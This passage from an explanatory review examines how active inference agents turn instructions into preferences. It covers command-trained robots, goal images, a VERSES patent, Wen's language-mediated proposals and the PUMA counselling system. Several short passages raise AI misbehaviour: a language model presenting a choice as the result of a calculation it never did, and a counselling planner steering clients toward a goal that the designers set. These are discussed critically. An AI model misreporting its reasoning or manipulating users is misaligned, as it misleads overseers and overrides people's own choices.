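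Another experiment shows how far the reward determined what a command meant. The researchers swapped the rules for two commands, so that a robot told "watch magenta pillar" earned its reward by going near the green pole, and the other way round. By the end of training, the robots did the swapped task 51% of the time on average, though individual robots ranged from 5% to 90%. Nine of the ten robots first learned the swapped commands, then got worse at them as they picked up the general meaning of the verbs, and later improved again. OIST's account of the study, *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, compares this to a child who says "went", then "goed", then "went" again.

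In both systems the words get their meaning from training, so the arm's network would presumably have learned swapped meanings too if its recordings had carried the wrong labels. After training, the arm can take on a new goal by searching for a plan that fits whatever sentence it receives. The vehicle uses its objective only during training, to learn which action to take, so changing how it scores outcomes would require more training.

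### A picture as the goal

A goal image avoids the need to learn what words mean, because it is already in the form of something the robot observes. Fujii and Murata (2025), in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, tested this on a physical robot arm that moves balls between a dish, a pot and a pan, and opens or closes the pot's lid. The preference distribution is a Gaussian centered on the goal image. Its log-preference, apart from a constant, is

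ln C(o) = −γ (o − goal image)²

where γ, the precision, sets how quickly the preference falls off as the camera image o departs from the goal. The robot considers 64 short action sequences learned from demonstrations, predicts the image each would lead to, and carries out the one with the lowest expected free energy.

It succeeded in 70.7% of 164 trials, compared with 24.4% for a robot that learned to imitate the demonstrations directly. Most failures came from wrong predictions. In some, the preference was correct, but the robot closed its gripper on nothing because its model wrongly predicted that the ball would end up in the right place anyway.

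A sentence usually specifies too little of the desired outcome. For example, "Put the blue ball in the pan" leaves open where the lid and the red ball should go. A photograph of the finished scene specifies too much, because it fixes the positions of the lid, the red ball and the arm, as well as the lighting, whether or not the speaker cares about them. The squared difference also gives each pixel the same weight, so large objects count for more than small ones. Suppose a misplaced lid changes ten times as many pixels as a misplaced ball, by the same amount each. The robot would then accept a misplaced ball to get the lid right, even if the person took the photograph only to show where the ball should go.

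This might explain some of the results of a second experiment, in a simulated room with a drawer, a sliding door and two lights. The same method succeeded on 93.8% of the drawer tasks but only 11.8% of the tasks with a small LED, and it never switched the light bulb. Fujii and Murata do not give a cause, and the robot may instead have predicted the effects of the switches badly. The imitation system succeeded on 52.6% of the bulb tasks, so the goal images did contain useful information about the bulb. The simulator could also supply goals as sentences, but the researchers used only images.

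Some goals cannot be expressed as a picture. A photograph of the closed pot looks the same whether or not the red ball is inside, so it cannot specify that the ball should be there, though a short sentence can. Likewise, a picture of a full cup on a table cannot specify that the robot should avoid spilling on the way. The designer would have to add preferences for the images along the route, or for hidden states.

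Neither form of goal specifies how strongly the robot should pursue it, and Fujii and Murata set this precision, γ, by hand. They tested a scene in which the blue ball was in the pan and the pot's lid was closed, so the robot did not know whether the pot held a red ball. Moving the blue ball to its goal had the lower expected free energy when γ was 100, but opening the lid had the lower value when γ was 0.0001.

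We can estimate where the change happens from the four scores they report. Opening the lid offered about 1.5 nats more information, while moving the ball brought the image closer to the goal by about 1,030 units of squared difference. The two actions therefore score equally at a precision of about 0.0015. At a precision of 100, moving the ball has an advantage of about 103,000 nats, which no realistic amount of information could outweigh. The researchers showed that changing the precision switches the robot between the two behaviors, but they did not test whether exploring helped it finish a task.

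### Whether the instruction changes what the robot does

A robot can complete a task without using its instruction if the scene already shows what the task is. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LangForce* with a vision-language-action model, a network that maps a camera image and a sentence directly to movements. Such models learn by imitating demonstrations and have no separate preference term. On 24 simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks, a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with them.

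The scenes in training closely resembled those in the test, and a given scene nearly always came with the same task. If every picture of an open drawer with a can beside it comes with "put the can in the drawer and close it", the picture is enough. Lian and colleagues express this as a limit on the information that the actions can carry about the instruction:

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

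The left side measures how much the action reveals about the instruction once the scene is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the scene. If the scene determines the instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side is too. A network can then imitate the data equally well without using the instruction.

The kitchen result shows that a model can do about as well on those tasks without instructions, but not that the model trained with instructions ignored them. Results on another benchmark, LIBERO, separate the two possibilities. In three of its four parts, each scene had one task, and the model without instructions succeeded between 86% and 99.6% of the time. In the fourth, the same arrangement of bowls, stove and drawer could go with several tasks, and the model without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the model that had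 them. The model trained with instructions clearly did use them when the scene alone did not identify the task.

Relying on the scene also worked badly in unfamiliar surroundings. After training on videos of real robots, the model without instructions fitted its training data fairly well but almost never succeeded in a simulator that looked different. The researchers' training method, LangForce, rewards a model for picking up information about the instruction that the scene doesn't supply. It raised success on the kitchen and tabletop tasks to 52.6%.

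An agent with an explicit preference term is safer in one respect, because the preference distribution enters the score of every policy and the planner cannot learn to leave it out. But the distribution also has to depend on what the person said. If a translator is trained on pictures of kitchens paired with instructions and goals, and each kitchen nearly always comes with one goal, the translator can learn to output that goal whatever the instruction is. The planner will then pursue it.

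The three active inference robots differ in how easily they could ignore a command. Fujii and Murata's robot compares every predicted image with the goal image, so it has no trained translator that could ignore the goal. The block-handling arm includes its sentence in the goal loss, although the term that favors familiar movements could pull a plan toward whatever usually happened in a similar scene. Tinker and colleagues' vehicle is closest to a vision-language-action model, because the command is one more input to a trained controller. However, its training strongly favored using the command, since each scene contained two objects and the six verbs allowed up to 12 different commands. A robot that ignored the command might still have reached the right goal by chance within an episode's 30 steps, but it seems unlikely to have done so 85% of the time.

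A designer can check for the problem by keeping the scene the same and changing only the instruction. A vision-language-action model allows only the robot's behavior to be compared, but if the agent has an explicit preference distribution, the designer can check that first. If the distribution stays the same when "put the bowl on the stove" becomes "put the bowl in the drawer", the fault is in the translator. If the distribution changes and the robot still goes to the stove, the fault may be in the generative model, or the change may have been too small to alter the ranking of policies.

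## Language models as goal writers: a 2025 patent and a laboratory assistant

The robots in the previous section had to learn what words meant before a sentence could guide them. A large language model has already learned this from text, so it could write goals for an agent that has no training in language. Two such proposals appeared in August 2025. VERSES, the company whose modelling guide suggested 6 for rain and −8 for no rain, received a US patent on a system in which a language model supplies an active inference agent with descriptions of its world. Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, published two papers in which the agent's preferences remain English sentences.

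### A patent on describing an agent's world

*Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent* (Petersen, Heins and colleagues, 2025) is US patent 12,393,581. Karl Friston is one of its 13 listed inventors. Its ten claims define what the patent protects, and claim 1 covers a system that works roughly as follows.

1. A person describes things in ordinary language, through an interface for creating, reading, updating and deleting records.
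2. A language model, or any other software that can do the job, turns each description into a vector.
3. The vector goes into a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them. The graph follows the rules of the Hyperspatial Modeling Language (HSML), which specify how the vector for each kind of thing is laid out.
4. Active inference software uses a model whose parameters correspond to the stored vectors. It computes the expected free energy of each available policy and controls a physical or virtual device.

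VERSES describes HSML as a kind of grammar for things and their relationships in space. In the tea example, the graph could hold an entry for the cup, with its position and how full it is, and a link from the cup to the tray. These are facts about the kitchen, so they would help fill in the agent's likelihood, transitions and initial beliefs (A, B and D), while "Don't spill it" is a preference and belongs in C.

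Claim 1 does not mention preferences, but it requires the software to compute expected free energy, which is usually defined in terms of a preference distribution, C. The wording would fit a system in which the language model writes the numbers in C equally as well as one in which an engineer types them in by hand. In VERSES (2025), the company's announcement of the patent, its chief technology officer, Hari Thiruvengada, speaks of expressing "domain models", which are accounts of how some part of the world works, in natural language. The announcement does not mention goals.

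A patent claim is also not evidence of how well a system performs. Claim 1 does not specify how accurately the language model must translate a description, so it could cover a system that translates badly.

### Preferences that stay in English

In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) proposes replacing all four parts of the generative model with sentences. The examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer the rule that transforms one colored grid into another. A sentence in B might say that the "rotate" operation turns a pattern clockwise by 90 degrees. One in C, which holds the preferences, calls for the agent to keep its solutions simple "with 95% confidence" while passing every test case.

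A language model then serves as the planning algorithm. It proposes policies, predicts in words where they would lead, and ranks them by reasoning about expected free energy. Wen suggests having the model work through both standard forms of the formula and keep revising until they lead to the same conclusion, because the two forms are equal and any disagreement would mean there is a mistake.

Wen imagines many such agents in a hierarchy, with human values at the top. Higher agents pass preferences down to lower ones, along with a precision that indicates how strongly each preference should apply.

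This design makes the first two of the five steps in turning an instruction into a preference distribution much easier. The language model can interpret an everyday sentence, and the goal can refer to anything the model can describe. But somebody or something still has to decide how much worse one outcome is than another. In Wen's design, this happens when the language model compares policies rather than when a designer writes C.

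### The laboratory assistant

Wen's second paper includes a worked example with numbers. Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, describes a robot that is preparing an enzyme assay, a test of how active an enzyme is. The robot has five preferences, each with what Wen calls a confidence weight:

- 0.95: no corrosive reagent touches the bench or the researcher
- 0.90: the enzyme keeps more than 90% of its activity
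- 0.85: the assay is complete within 30 minutes
- 0.80: the robot wastes little reagent, using less than 10% more than it needs
- 0.75: the robot keeps a detailed log

The robot starts with a probability of 0.85 that its solution has the right acidity, a pH of 7.4. Then its camera shows that an indicator has turned yellow, which means that the pH has fallen below 7 and the solution is too acidic. The robot raises the probability that the pH is below 7 to 0.94 and considers four policies. It could measure the pH and then carefully add a base (sodium hydroxide), add 10 microliters of base at once, ask a human for help, or throw the solution away and start again.

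It picks the first policy because that has the lowest score. The probe shows a pH of 6.2. Since each microliter of base raises the pH by 0.2, the robot adds six, one per second, and checks for spills. The final pH is 7.38, and the correction has taken four minutes.

Wen wrote this sequence to illustrate the proposal, not to report an experiment. Wen calls *The Missing Reward* a conceptual paper that leaves open how the language model would connect to the active inference calculations. The example is still useful because it is specific enough to check.

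Some of Wen's calculations are correct. If the indicator turns yellow 95% of the time when the pH is below 7 and 1% of the time when it is 7.4, and those are the only two possibilities, Bayes' rule gives the 0.94 that Wen reports. The amount of base is also correct, but the scores for the four policies have problems.

| Policy | Information gain | Preference alignment | Risk | Wen's score | Score by Wen's formula |
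|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure, then add base carefully | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −1.85 |
| Add base at once | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Ask a human | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Discard and restart | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Wen's pseudocode defines the score as negative information gain minus preference alignment, the first form of expected free energy. Applying this definition to the table gives the numbers in the last column. Wen's scores are evenly spaced and the calculated ones are not, so no change of units or starting point can turn the calculated numbers into Wen's.

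The values in the preference alignment column also don't fit the pseudocode, which defines preference alignment as the expected logarithm of a probability. For yes-or-no outcomes such as a spill, a probability is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most zero, so no policy can have an alignment of 0.95. The entries look more like scores out of 1 for how well each policy suits the preferences. The meaning of "risk" has changed too. In the theory it is a divergence between two distributions, but Wen explains the first policy's risk of 0.05 by saying that careful handling makes a spill unlikely, which suggests that the column gives the chance of a spill.

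The policies rank in the same order under both sets of scores, and Wen's robot always takes the policy with the lowest score, so its choice does not change. This agreement is weak evidence that the method works, because any rule that rewards information gain and preference alignment would give the same order, whatever weight it puts on each. Measuring first ranks highest on both, followed by asking a human, adding base at once, and starting again. Measuring first also has the lowest risk. The example never makes the robot choose between two things it wants, which is when the numbers in a preference distribution matter.

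### What a weight of 0.95 permits

Wen does not say how the weights enter the score, so we have to interpret them to work out what the robot would do when its preferences conflict. The most direct reading treats each weight as a probability in the preference distribution. Suppose the robot has a separate yes-or-no observation channel for each preference. Its spill detector would then have a preferred probability of 0.95 for "no spill" and 0.05 for "spill", a difference in log-preference of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 nats. For meeting the deadline, the difference is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73 nats.

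Suppose two policies are equally informative. One is certain to avoid a spill but miss the deadline. The other meets the deadline but causes a spill with probability p. The first loses 1.73 nats and the second loses 2.94p nats on average, so the robot will risk spilling a corrosive chemical to meet the deadline whenever p is below 1.73/2.94, or about 59%. The same calculation works for the other preferences.

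| Preference | Weight | Loss if it fails (nats) | Spill chance accepted to avoid certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrosive spill | 0.95 | 2.94 | – |
| Enzyme stays active | 0.90 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Finish within 30 minutes | 0.85 | 1.73 | 59% |
| Little waste | 0.80 | 1.39 | 47% |
| Detailed log | 0.75 | 1.10 | 37% |

This robot would rather run a 37% risk of a spill than leave its log incomplete. Because losses in separate channels add up, an assay that is both late and wasteful has a total loss of 3.12 nats, and the robot would choose even a guaranteed spill over that. The weights put the five preferences in a sensible order, so a person reading the list would probably approve of it but would be unlikely to guess these trade-offs.

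Raising the preferred probability of no spill lowers the risk the robot accepts only slowly. With 0.99 instead of 0.95, the robot accepts a 38% chance of a spill to meet its deadline, and with 0.999 it accepts 25%. Even if the preferred probability of a spill is one in a million, it accepts 13%. The loss from a spill depends on the logarithm of that probability, so each extra nine adds only about 2.3 nats.

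Suppose the laboratory will tolerate at most a 1% chance of a spill for the sake of the deadline. The loss from a spill then has to be 100 times the loss from being late, or about 173 nats, and the preferred probability of a spill has to be near 10⁻⁷⁵. No one would give that number when asked how strongly they want to avoid a spill. Software might also be unable to store it, because the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning cannot represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The entry would become zero, and the robot would reject every policy with any chance of a spill.

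The conflict between safety and speed can arise in Wen's own scenario with one small change. Suppose the indicator turns yellow when only three minutes remain, and adding the base is the robot's last step. The careful procedure takes four minutes, so it will miss the deadline, as will asking a human or starting again. The scores below hold if the risk column gives the chance of a spill, the information gains are in nats, and the other three preferences fare equally well under every policy. They omit a constant shared by all four policies.

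- Measure, then add base carefully: 0.15 for the risk of a spill, plus 1.73 for being late, minus 0.9 for information, which makes 0.98.
- Add base at once: 0.88 for the risk of a spill, minus 0.1 for information, which makes 0.78.
- Ask a human: 1.53.
- Discard and restart: 2.03.

The robot adds the base at once and takes a 30% chance of a spill. Wen uses the laboratory example to warn against this behavior. Wen argues that a robot trained by reward and told to "complete the assay efficiently" might pour in concentrated base and splash it, whereas safety preferences in C would lead an active inference agent to measure first. Wen presents this as a way to avoid reward engineering, but the preferences produce the careful behavior only if their numbers are right. With a weight of 0.99 on avoiding spills, the careful policy would score 1.06 and the hasty one 1.28, so the robot would measure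 the pH and finish late. The choice depends on whether the weight is 0.95 or 0.99. That difference changes the log-preference for a spill by 1.6 nats, far more than the error bound derived earlier allows for two policies 0.2 nats apart.

Information gain can make matters worse. Suppose the robot believes there is a 5% chance that its pipette is faulty, that a faulty pipette always spills, and that a sound one never does. Using this pipette will reveal whether it is faulty, while using one already known to be sound provides no information. On the spill channel, the known pipette has an expected free energy of 0.05 nats, and the doubtful one has zero. The robot prefers the doubtful pipette because its predicted 5% spill rate exactly matches the preference distribution. A person who says "95% no spills" is probably expressing how much they care, but the planner treats a 5% spill rate as part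 of the goal.

Wen's word "confidence" could also mean how sure the robot is that the researcher holds each preference. A weight of 0.95 would then not measure how bad a spill is, and the robot would need a second number for that. Or the weights could be precisions, like those that higher agents pass down in Wen's hierarchy. They would then multiply log-preferences that the designer sets separately. If the designer set a spill and a missed deadline as equally bad, weights of 0.95 and 0.85 would leave them almost equally bad, and the robot would accept an 89% chance of a spill to be on time.

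A language model might also ignore the arithmetic and rely on what it learned about laboratories in training. A current model would very probably refuse to accept a 59% chance of a corrosive spill to save a few minutes, which is an advantage of keeping preferences in words. But because the refusal would not come from the weights in C, people could not reliably predict or change the robot's behavior by reading or editing those weights.

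### How well language models state probabilities

Wen's assistant needs its language model to supply numbers that describe the world, such as the chance that a hurried robot will spill something, and numbers that describe what the researcher wants. Researchers have tested how well language models supply the first kind.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six models to estimate 178 quantities drawn from data on health, jobs and company finance. A typical quantity was the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a blood mercury level in a certain range. The researchers combined such conditions at random so that the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. For each quantity, a model had to choose a probability distribution and set its parameters, much as a translator would have to for a goal.

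On average, these distributions were about as informative as five records drawn at random from the data, though results varied by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a five-record estimate for 74% of the health questions, about half of the finance questions and 37% of the questions about jobs. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Renda and colleagues excluded the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, because it misinterpreted units. A translator would make a comparable mistake if it wrote log-preferences when the planner takes probabilities as input.

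The estimates were more useful as a starting point. When the researchers combined o4-mini's distribution with five real records, the result beat an estimate from the same five records alone about 70% of the time in each subject. An active inference agent can similarly combine its initial beliefs about the world with what it observes. In Wen's example, the robot starts out believing that 5% of assays turn acidic unexpectedly, and raises this to 15% after it happens once. That is reasonable if the original 5% carried as much weight as about eight or nine past assays. But nothing comparable corrects the robot's preferences, so after a spill it may raise its estimate of how often it spills and still be just as willing to risk another.

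More recent models also understate their uncertainty. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) put 400 questions about personality, health and jobs to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model had to give an estimate and a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

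Larger models did better. The ranges from Claude Opus 4.5 contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Letting models reason for longer made no consistent difference. GPT-5.2 was more accurate at medium effort than at low, but across all the reasoning models, longer reasoning widened the ranges without making them contain the true value significantly more often. Wen's proposal relies on language models becoming better Bayesian reasoners as their reasoning improves. Hobor and colleagues' results suggest that a more capable model would help, but that more thinking by the same model may not. The models they tested date from 2025, and the strongest current models may well do better.

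Some of the errors were in a consistent direction. On one set of health questions, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. A robot with the same tendency would underestimate how often common accidents happen. If it put the chance of a spill at 18% when the real figure was 40%, it would take risks that the researcher would reject, even with a perfect preference distribution. In a small trial, web search made the estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly worse.

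Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the overconfidence with a method called conformal prediction. They used 30% of the questions to compare each error with the width of the model's range and calculate the factor by which the ranges had to be widened to contain the truth 95% of the time. They then widened the ranges for the remaining questions by the same factor, which brought the proportion containing the truth close to 95% in most cases. The method does not change the estimates themselves, so a planner that needs a single probability gains little from it.

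Conformal prediction also requires questions with known answers. Health surveys supply these for facts such as how many Americans have smoked 100 cigarettes, but no public dataset supplies them for preferences, such as how many nats a particular researcher would give up to avoid a spill. These studies therefore bear directly on the numbers in A, B and D but only indirectly on C, and they do not show whether a language model's preference distributions would be too extreme or too mild. If the weights in Wen's example are probabilities, they are far too mild, which is the opposite of the overconfidence that Hobor and colleagues measured.

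Research on statistical models has found a difficulty closer to that of writing C. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) examines a method in which a language model reads a description of a problem and gives a starting guess, with its uncertainty, for how strongly each factor affects the result. It cites Riegler and colleagues, who identified getting the scale of these numbers right as the central unsolved difficulty. Scale also determines the outcome in most of the examples above. A language model can easily tell that a spill is worse than a delay, but the robot's behavior depends on whether the spill is twice as bad or a hundred times as bad.

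The same study includes a stress test in which the researchers chose the true effects at random before consulting the model, so nothing it had learned could help. A translator is in a similar position when a speaker's priorities are unusual or private. It can produce a number, but the number will reflect what people generally want. A designer might detect this by adapting AutoElicit, a method described in the study that asks a model the same question in many wordings and combines the answers. If the loss from a spill ranged from 3 to 50 nats across wordings, the designer would know not to rely on any single answer. Agreement would be less informative, since the model could make the same wrong assumption every time.

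### The case for readable preferences

Wen argues for writing preferences as sentences mainly because people can read them. In Wen's view, a conventional active inference agent's preferences are "no more transparent than neural network weights" when the environment is complex. Writing the matrices takes rare expertise, and matrix-based models struggle to scale to real environments. If preferences are in English and separate from beliefs, a person can read an agent's preferences instead of inferring them from its behavior, and can correct them by editing a sentence. Any intermediate goals the agent adopted would also have to be in English, as extensions of its core preferences, so a reviewer could trace them back to those preferences.

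Wen supports this by comparing people with monkeys. Monkeys need about a year of training to master the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the player must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, while a person can learn the task from a short explanation. Wen compares reinforcement learning to the monkeys' training and hopes that agents instructed in language will learn more like people.

The comparison with neural network weights is too strong for small models, since anyone can understand at least the order of the three numbers in the tea example. It is more convincing for an agent with hundreds of observation channels. But the laboratory example shows that sentences can obscure preferences too. "No corrosive reagents should contact bench or researcher" sounds like an absolute rule, but its weight of 0.95 means the robot will trade it off against punctuality. People can learn a task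 from a short explanation partly because they already share most of the speaker's priorities, which an explicit preference distribution has to contain as numbers.

Wen concedes that the proposal's safety benefits are hypothetical and names four ways it could fail. Reasoning in natural language may require enough computation to cancel out the benefits, and may be hard to debug. Language may not make the agents as transparent as hoped. Agents that evolve in the real world could find dangerous ways to optimize. A large hierarchy of specialized agents might become hard to coordinate. In *The Missing Reward*, Wen adds that language models still make serious mistakes in long chains of reasoning, and describes the proposal as one for future models.

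The second of these concerns matters most for translating goals. Wen warns that Constitutional AI, which trains a language model to follow written principles, may teach the model to produce statements that sound safe but have no connection to its behavior. Wen believes that active inference offers stronger guarantees because of its mathematical basis. Those guarantees hold only if the agent computes expected free energy from its preferences, and the scores in the laboratory example do not follow from the formula given for them. A language model that wrote a similar table during a real assay could present its choice as the result of a calculation it had not done. Wen's consistency check would catch this. For the careful policy, the first form of the formula gives −1.85, and the second could give that number only if observation ambiguity were −1.90. Observation ambiguity is an entropy, which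 cannot be negative for yes-or-no observations.

A designer could keep much of the readability by having the language model propose numbers for C and ordinary software work out the trade-offs they imply. The researcher would then see a statement such as "To finish on time, the robot will accept up to a 59% chance of a corrosive spill." Most people could tell at once that this was wrong and say what chance they would accept. Decision theorists measure the strength of preferences in roughly this way, by asking people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble.

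One such answer does not determine the whole distribution. A researcher who will accept a 1% chance of a spill has rated a spill 100 times as bad as a delay, but has not set the size of either loss. The program could keep the deadline at 1.73 nats and raise the spill to 173, or keep the spill at 2.94 nats and lower the deadline to 0.03 by changing its weight from 0.85 to 0.507. Both versions trade spills against delays at the same rate. But in the second, the robot will miss its deadline for any measurement expected to yield more than 0.03 nats of information. The researcher therefore also has to say how much time the robot may spend gathering information.

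## A counselling system that plans toward preferred client replies

Wen's laboratory assistant has not been built, but a system with a similar design has. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes PUMA, a dialogue system in which language models update beliefs, predict outcomes and choose actions. PUMA plays the counsellor in motivational interviewing, a method for helping people who are unsure about changing a habit such as smoking. The counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change instead of supplying them.

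The hidden state is the client's readiness to change, which has three stages. In precontemplation, the client does not see the behavior as a problem. In contemplation, the client sees the problem but is torn about what to do. In preparation, the client is planning concrete steps.

### One turn of the conversation

PUMA uses an ordinary language model with a different fixed prompt for each job. Each turn goes roughly as follows.

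1. The client says something, and the model judges which stage the client is in. PUMA blends this judgment with the stage it predicted on the previous turn, giving the prediction a weight of 35%.
2. The model revises two lists of written rules. One describes how this client talks in each stage, for instance in short acknowledgments. The other describes how the client's stage changes after each kind of counsellor action. These lists do the work of A and B in a conventional agent.
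3. The model picks one of 17 actions from a standard coding scheme for counsellors, such as an open question, a reflection of what the client said, a reframing or a warning.
4. Another prompt turns the action into a reply, using the recent conversation and stored memories.
5. The model predicts the client's next stage, which feeds into step 1 of the next turn.

For step 3, Luo and colleagues derive this objective, where a is an action, s′ is the client's next stage, o′ is the client's next reply and C is the preference distribution:

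G(a) = E[ H( q(s′ | o′, a) ) ] + E[ −ln C(o′) ]

The first term is the uncertainty about the client's stage that will remain after the reply, and the second is the pragmatic value with its sign reversed. As before, lower scores are better.

Luo and colleagues simplify the usual expected free energy. Information gain is the uncertainty about the client's stage before the reply minus the uncertainty after it, and they drop the first part because they expect it to be almost the same for every action. However, it can differ between actions. Suppose one action is certain to leave the client in contemplation, while another has an even chance of moving the client to preparation, and the reply will then identify the stage with 90% reliability. The first action has no information gain and the second has 0.368 nats. But the uncertainty remaining after the reply is zero for the first action and 0.325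 nats for the second, so the simplified term ranks the first action higher.

### Where the preferences come from

The formula needs a value of C for every possible client reply, and Luo and colleagues do not list any. Their hyperparameters weight information at 0.4 and preferences at 0.6, but these weights only scale preferences that somebody has already specified.

The prompt for choosing an action gives the language model the client's current stage, up to 800 characters from each list of rules, and the available actions. The model must consider what it still needs to learn about the client, which action "would best advance the patient toward change", and how to avoid repeating itself. It returns only the name of an action. The prompt contains neither the two weights nor a request for probabilities, so the language model makes the trade-off by judgment, much as in Wen's proposal.

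PUMA therefore does not translate instructions at run time. Its designers wrote the goal once, as the phrase about advancing toward change, and it is the same for every client. The prompt has no slot for a goal or for the client's latest words. If a client says, "I don't want to talk about quitting," this can affect the estimated stage and the wording of the reply, but the planner still searches for the action that best promotes change.

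The formula defines preferences over what the client says, while the designers presumably care about what the client intends. PUMA's rules for judging the stage allow the two to differ a fair amount. They count tentative phrases such as "I'll try" as preparation, though people also say "I'll try" to end a conversation politely.

### Results with simulated clients

Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on simulated clients, using profiles from *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025). Yang's team had written 38 profiles from transcripts of counselling sessions. Luo's team removed duplicates and kept only clients who started in precontemplation. The reported percentages are consistent with 29 clients having one conversation each. Every counsellor was run on both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models.

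The table gives the share of clients who reached preparation, and the success rates Yang and colleagues found when they tested three of the same methods earlier. Their own counsellor, CAMI, searches for topics that might motivate the client. DIIR follows rules learned from good counselling sessions, and CoS picks a counselling strategy before it writes each reply.

| Counsellor | Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Luo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o |
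|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 75.9% | 83.0% | – |
| DIIR | 52.0% | 59.0% | 34.7% |
| CAMI (full version) | 28.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| CoS | 7.0% | 3.0% | 37.9% |

PUMA's lead over DIIR is large with both models, and with Qwen3-8B it is 22 clients to 15. But CAMI comfortably beat DIIR in its own designers' test and lost badly to it in this one. The two tests used different language models, simulated clients and definitions of success, so their percentages are not comparable. Still, the reversal suggests that the ranking of counsellors depends a good deal on how the test is built, and in both cases the system that came first belonged to the people who built the test.

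Luo and colleagues also removed parts of PUMA to see which ones mattered. When they removed selection by expected free energy, removed the prior belief, or hid the rules from the planner, 62.1% of clients (18 of 29) reached preparation in each case. With neither the rules nor the selection step, 55.2% still did. A difference of four clients could easily be chance. Since the selection step is a prompt, the comparison shows at most that choosing an action deliberately helps. A test of whether the balance between learning and goal-seeking helps would keep the prompt and delete only the line about what the counsellor still needs to learn.

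Belief updating also helped modestly. On recorded sessions, PUMA correctly identified the client's current stage 68.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a single prompt containing the whole conversation.

### How a simulated client changes its mind

The simulated client, DynPatient, follows explicit rules. Each profile supplies "triggers", sentences about the client's beliefs, motivations and acceptable plans. The client "discovers" a trigger when a counsellor's reply is similar enough to it in meaning. The client moves to contemplation after discovering 30% of the triggers, and to preparation when a readiness score passes a threshold.

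Vague encouragement has little effect on this client, which is presumably why CoS moved so few. In this respect, the client is an improvement on many simulated clients. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, found that such clients often switch from resistance to compliance after a few turns, which inflates the counsellor's score. Experts who reviewed simulated Japanese-language sessions for *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) complained that the clients showed little resistance or ambivalence.

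DynPatient has a different weakness. The first time a counsellor mentions an acceptable plan, the client's readiness rises by 0.5, whether the counsellor draws the plan out of the client or announces it. In motivational interviewing, the client is supposed to voice the reasons for change. The bonus equals the entire default threshold for preparation, though most thresholds presumably differ because Luo and colleagues set them by replaying the original sessions. The rules also never move a client back a stage, but someone torn about smoking may well plan to quit on Monday and drop the idea on Tuesday.

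Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a stricter client simulator for smoking cessation counselling in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*. Its clients reveal a motivation only when the counsellor asks for that kind of information. They refuse early requests for a commitment and end the session if the counsellor keeps making them. PUMA's success rate with such clients would be more informative. Luo and colleagues treat their results as a comparison between counsellors under controlled conditions, not as evidence of clinical effectiveness.

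They also had a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, rate the quality of the counselling from 1 to 5. PUMA with Qwen3-8B scored 4.37, and the human counsellors in the original sessions scored 3.85. This is weak evidence that PUMA counsels better than people. In Yang and colleagues' study, three co-authors, two of them counselling experts, rated sessions on the same four scales and scored good human counsellors above CAMI on every scale. No human experts rated PUMA. Qin and colleagues found that language-model judges gave the highest scores to general-purpose models, which handled difficult clients by falling back on safe questions and general information. A fluent, agreeable counsellor can score well with such a judge without addressing what the client is resisting.

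### Whose goal the system pursues

The clients in the main test were all in precontemplation, the stage in which a person is not considering change, so they had not asked for it and the designers set the goal. Yang and colleagues' prompts at least have a slot for a goal, such as giving up smoking, though the researchers fill it in, not the client.

The test could not show whether this goal was right for a particular client. Yang and colleagues based every simulated client on the profile of someone whom human counsellors had successfully motivated to change, and nobody in the test has good reasons to stay as they are. The quality ratings have the same limitation. Two of the four scales measure how well the counsellor encourages talk in favor of change and softens talk against it. The scales come from CASAA, an addiction research center at the University of New Mexico, whose manual warns that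 they may not suit sessions without a specific change goal.

Counsellors have long argued about whether to steer clients. Miller (2012), who published the first paper on motivational interviewing, holds in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* that a counsellor should make this choice consciously. He would steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, but not a person who wants help deciding whether to have children. The choice matters because steering works, as people who argue for a position without feeling coerced tend to move toward it.

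That is also the basis of an ethical objection. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* warns that drawing out only the talk that favors one outcome may distort a person's decision by playing down good reasons against that outcome. One reply is that the method often fails, which suggests that it works only on motivation people already have. But the same paper points out that failing to manipulate some people does not show that the method manipulated nobody. The objection is stronger for a planner, which would learn about the client partly to steer them better.

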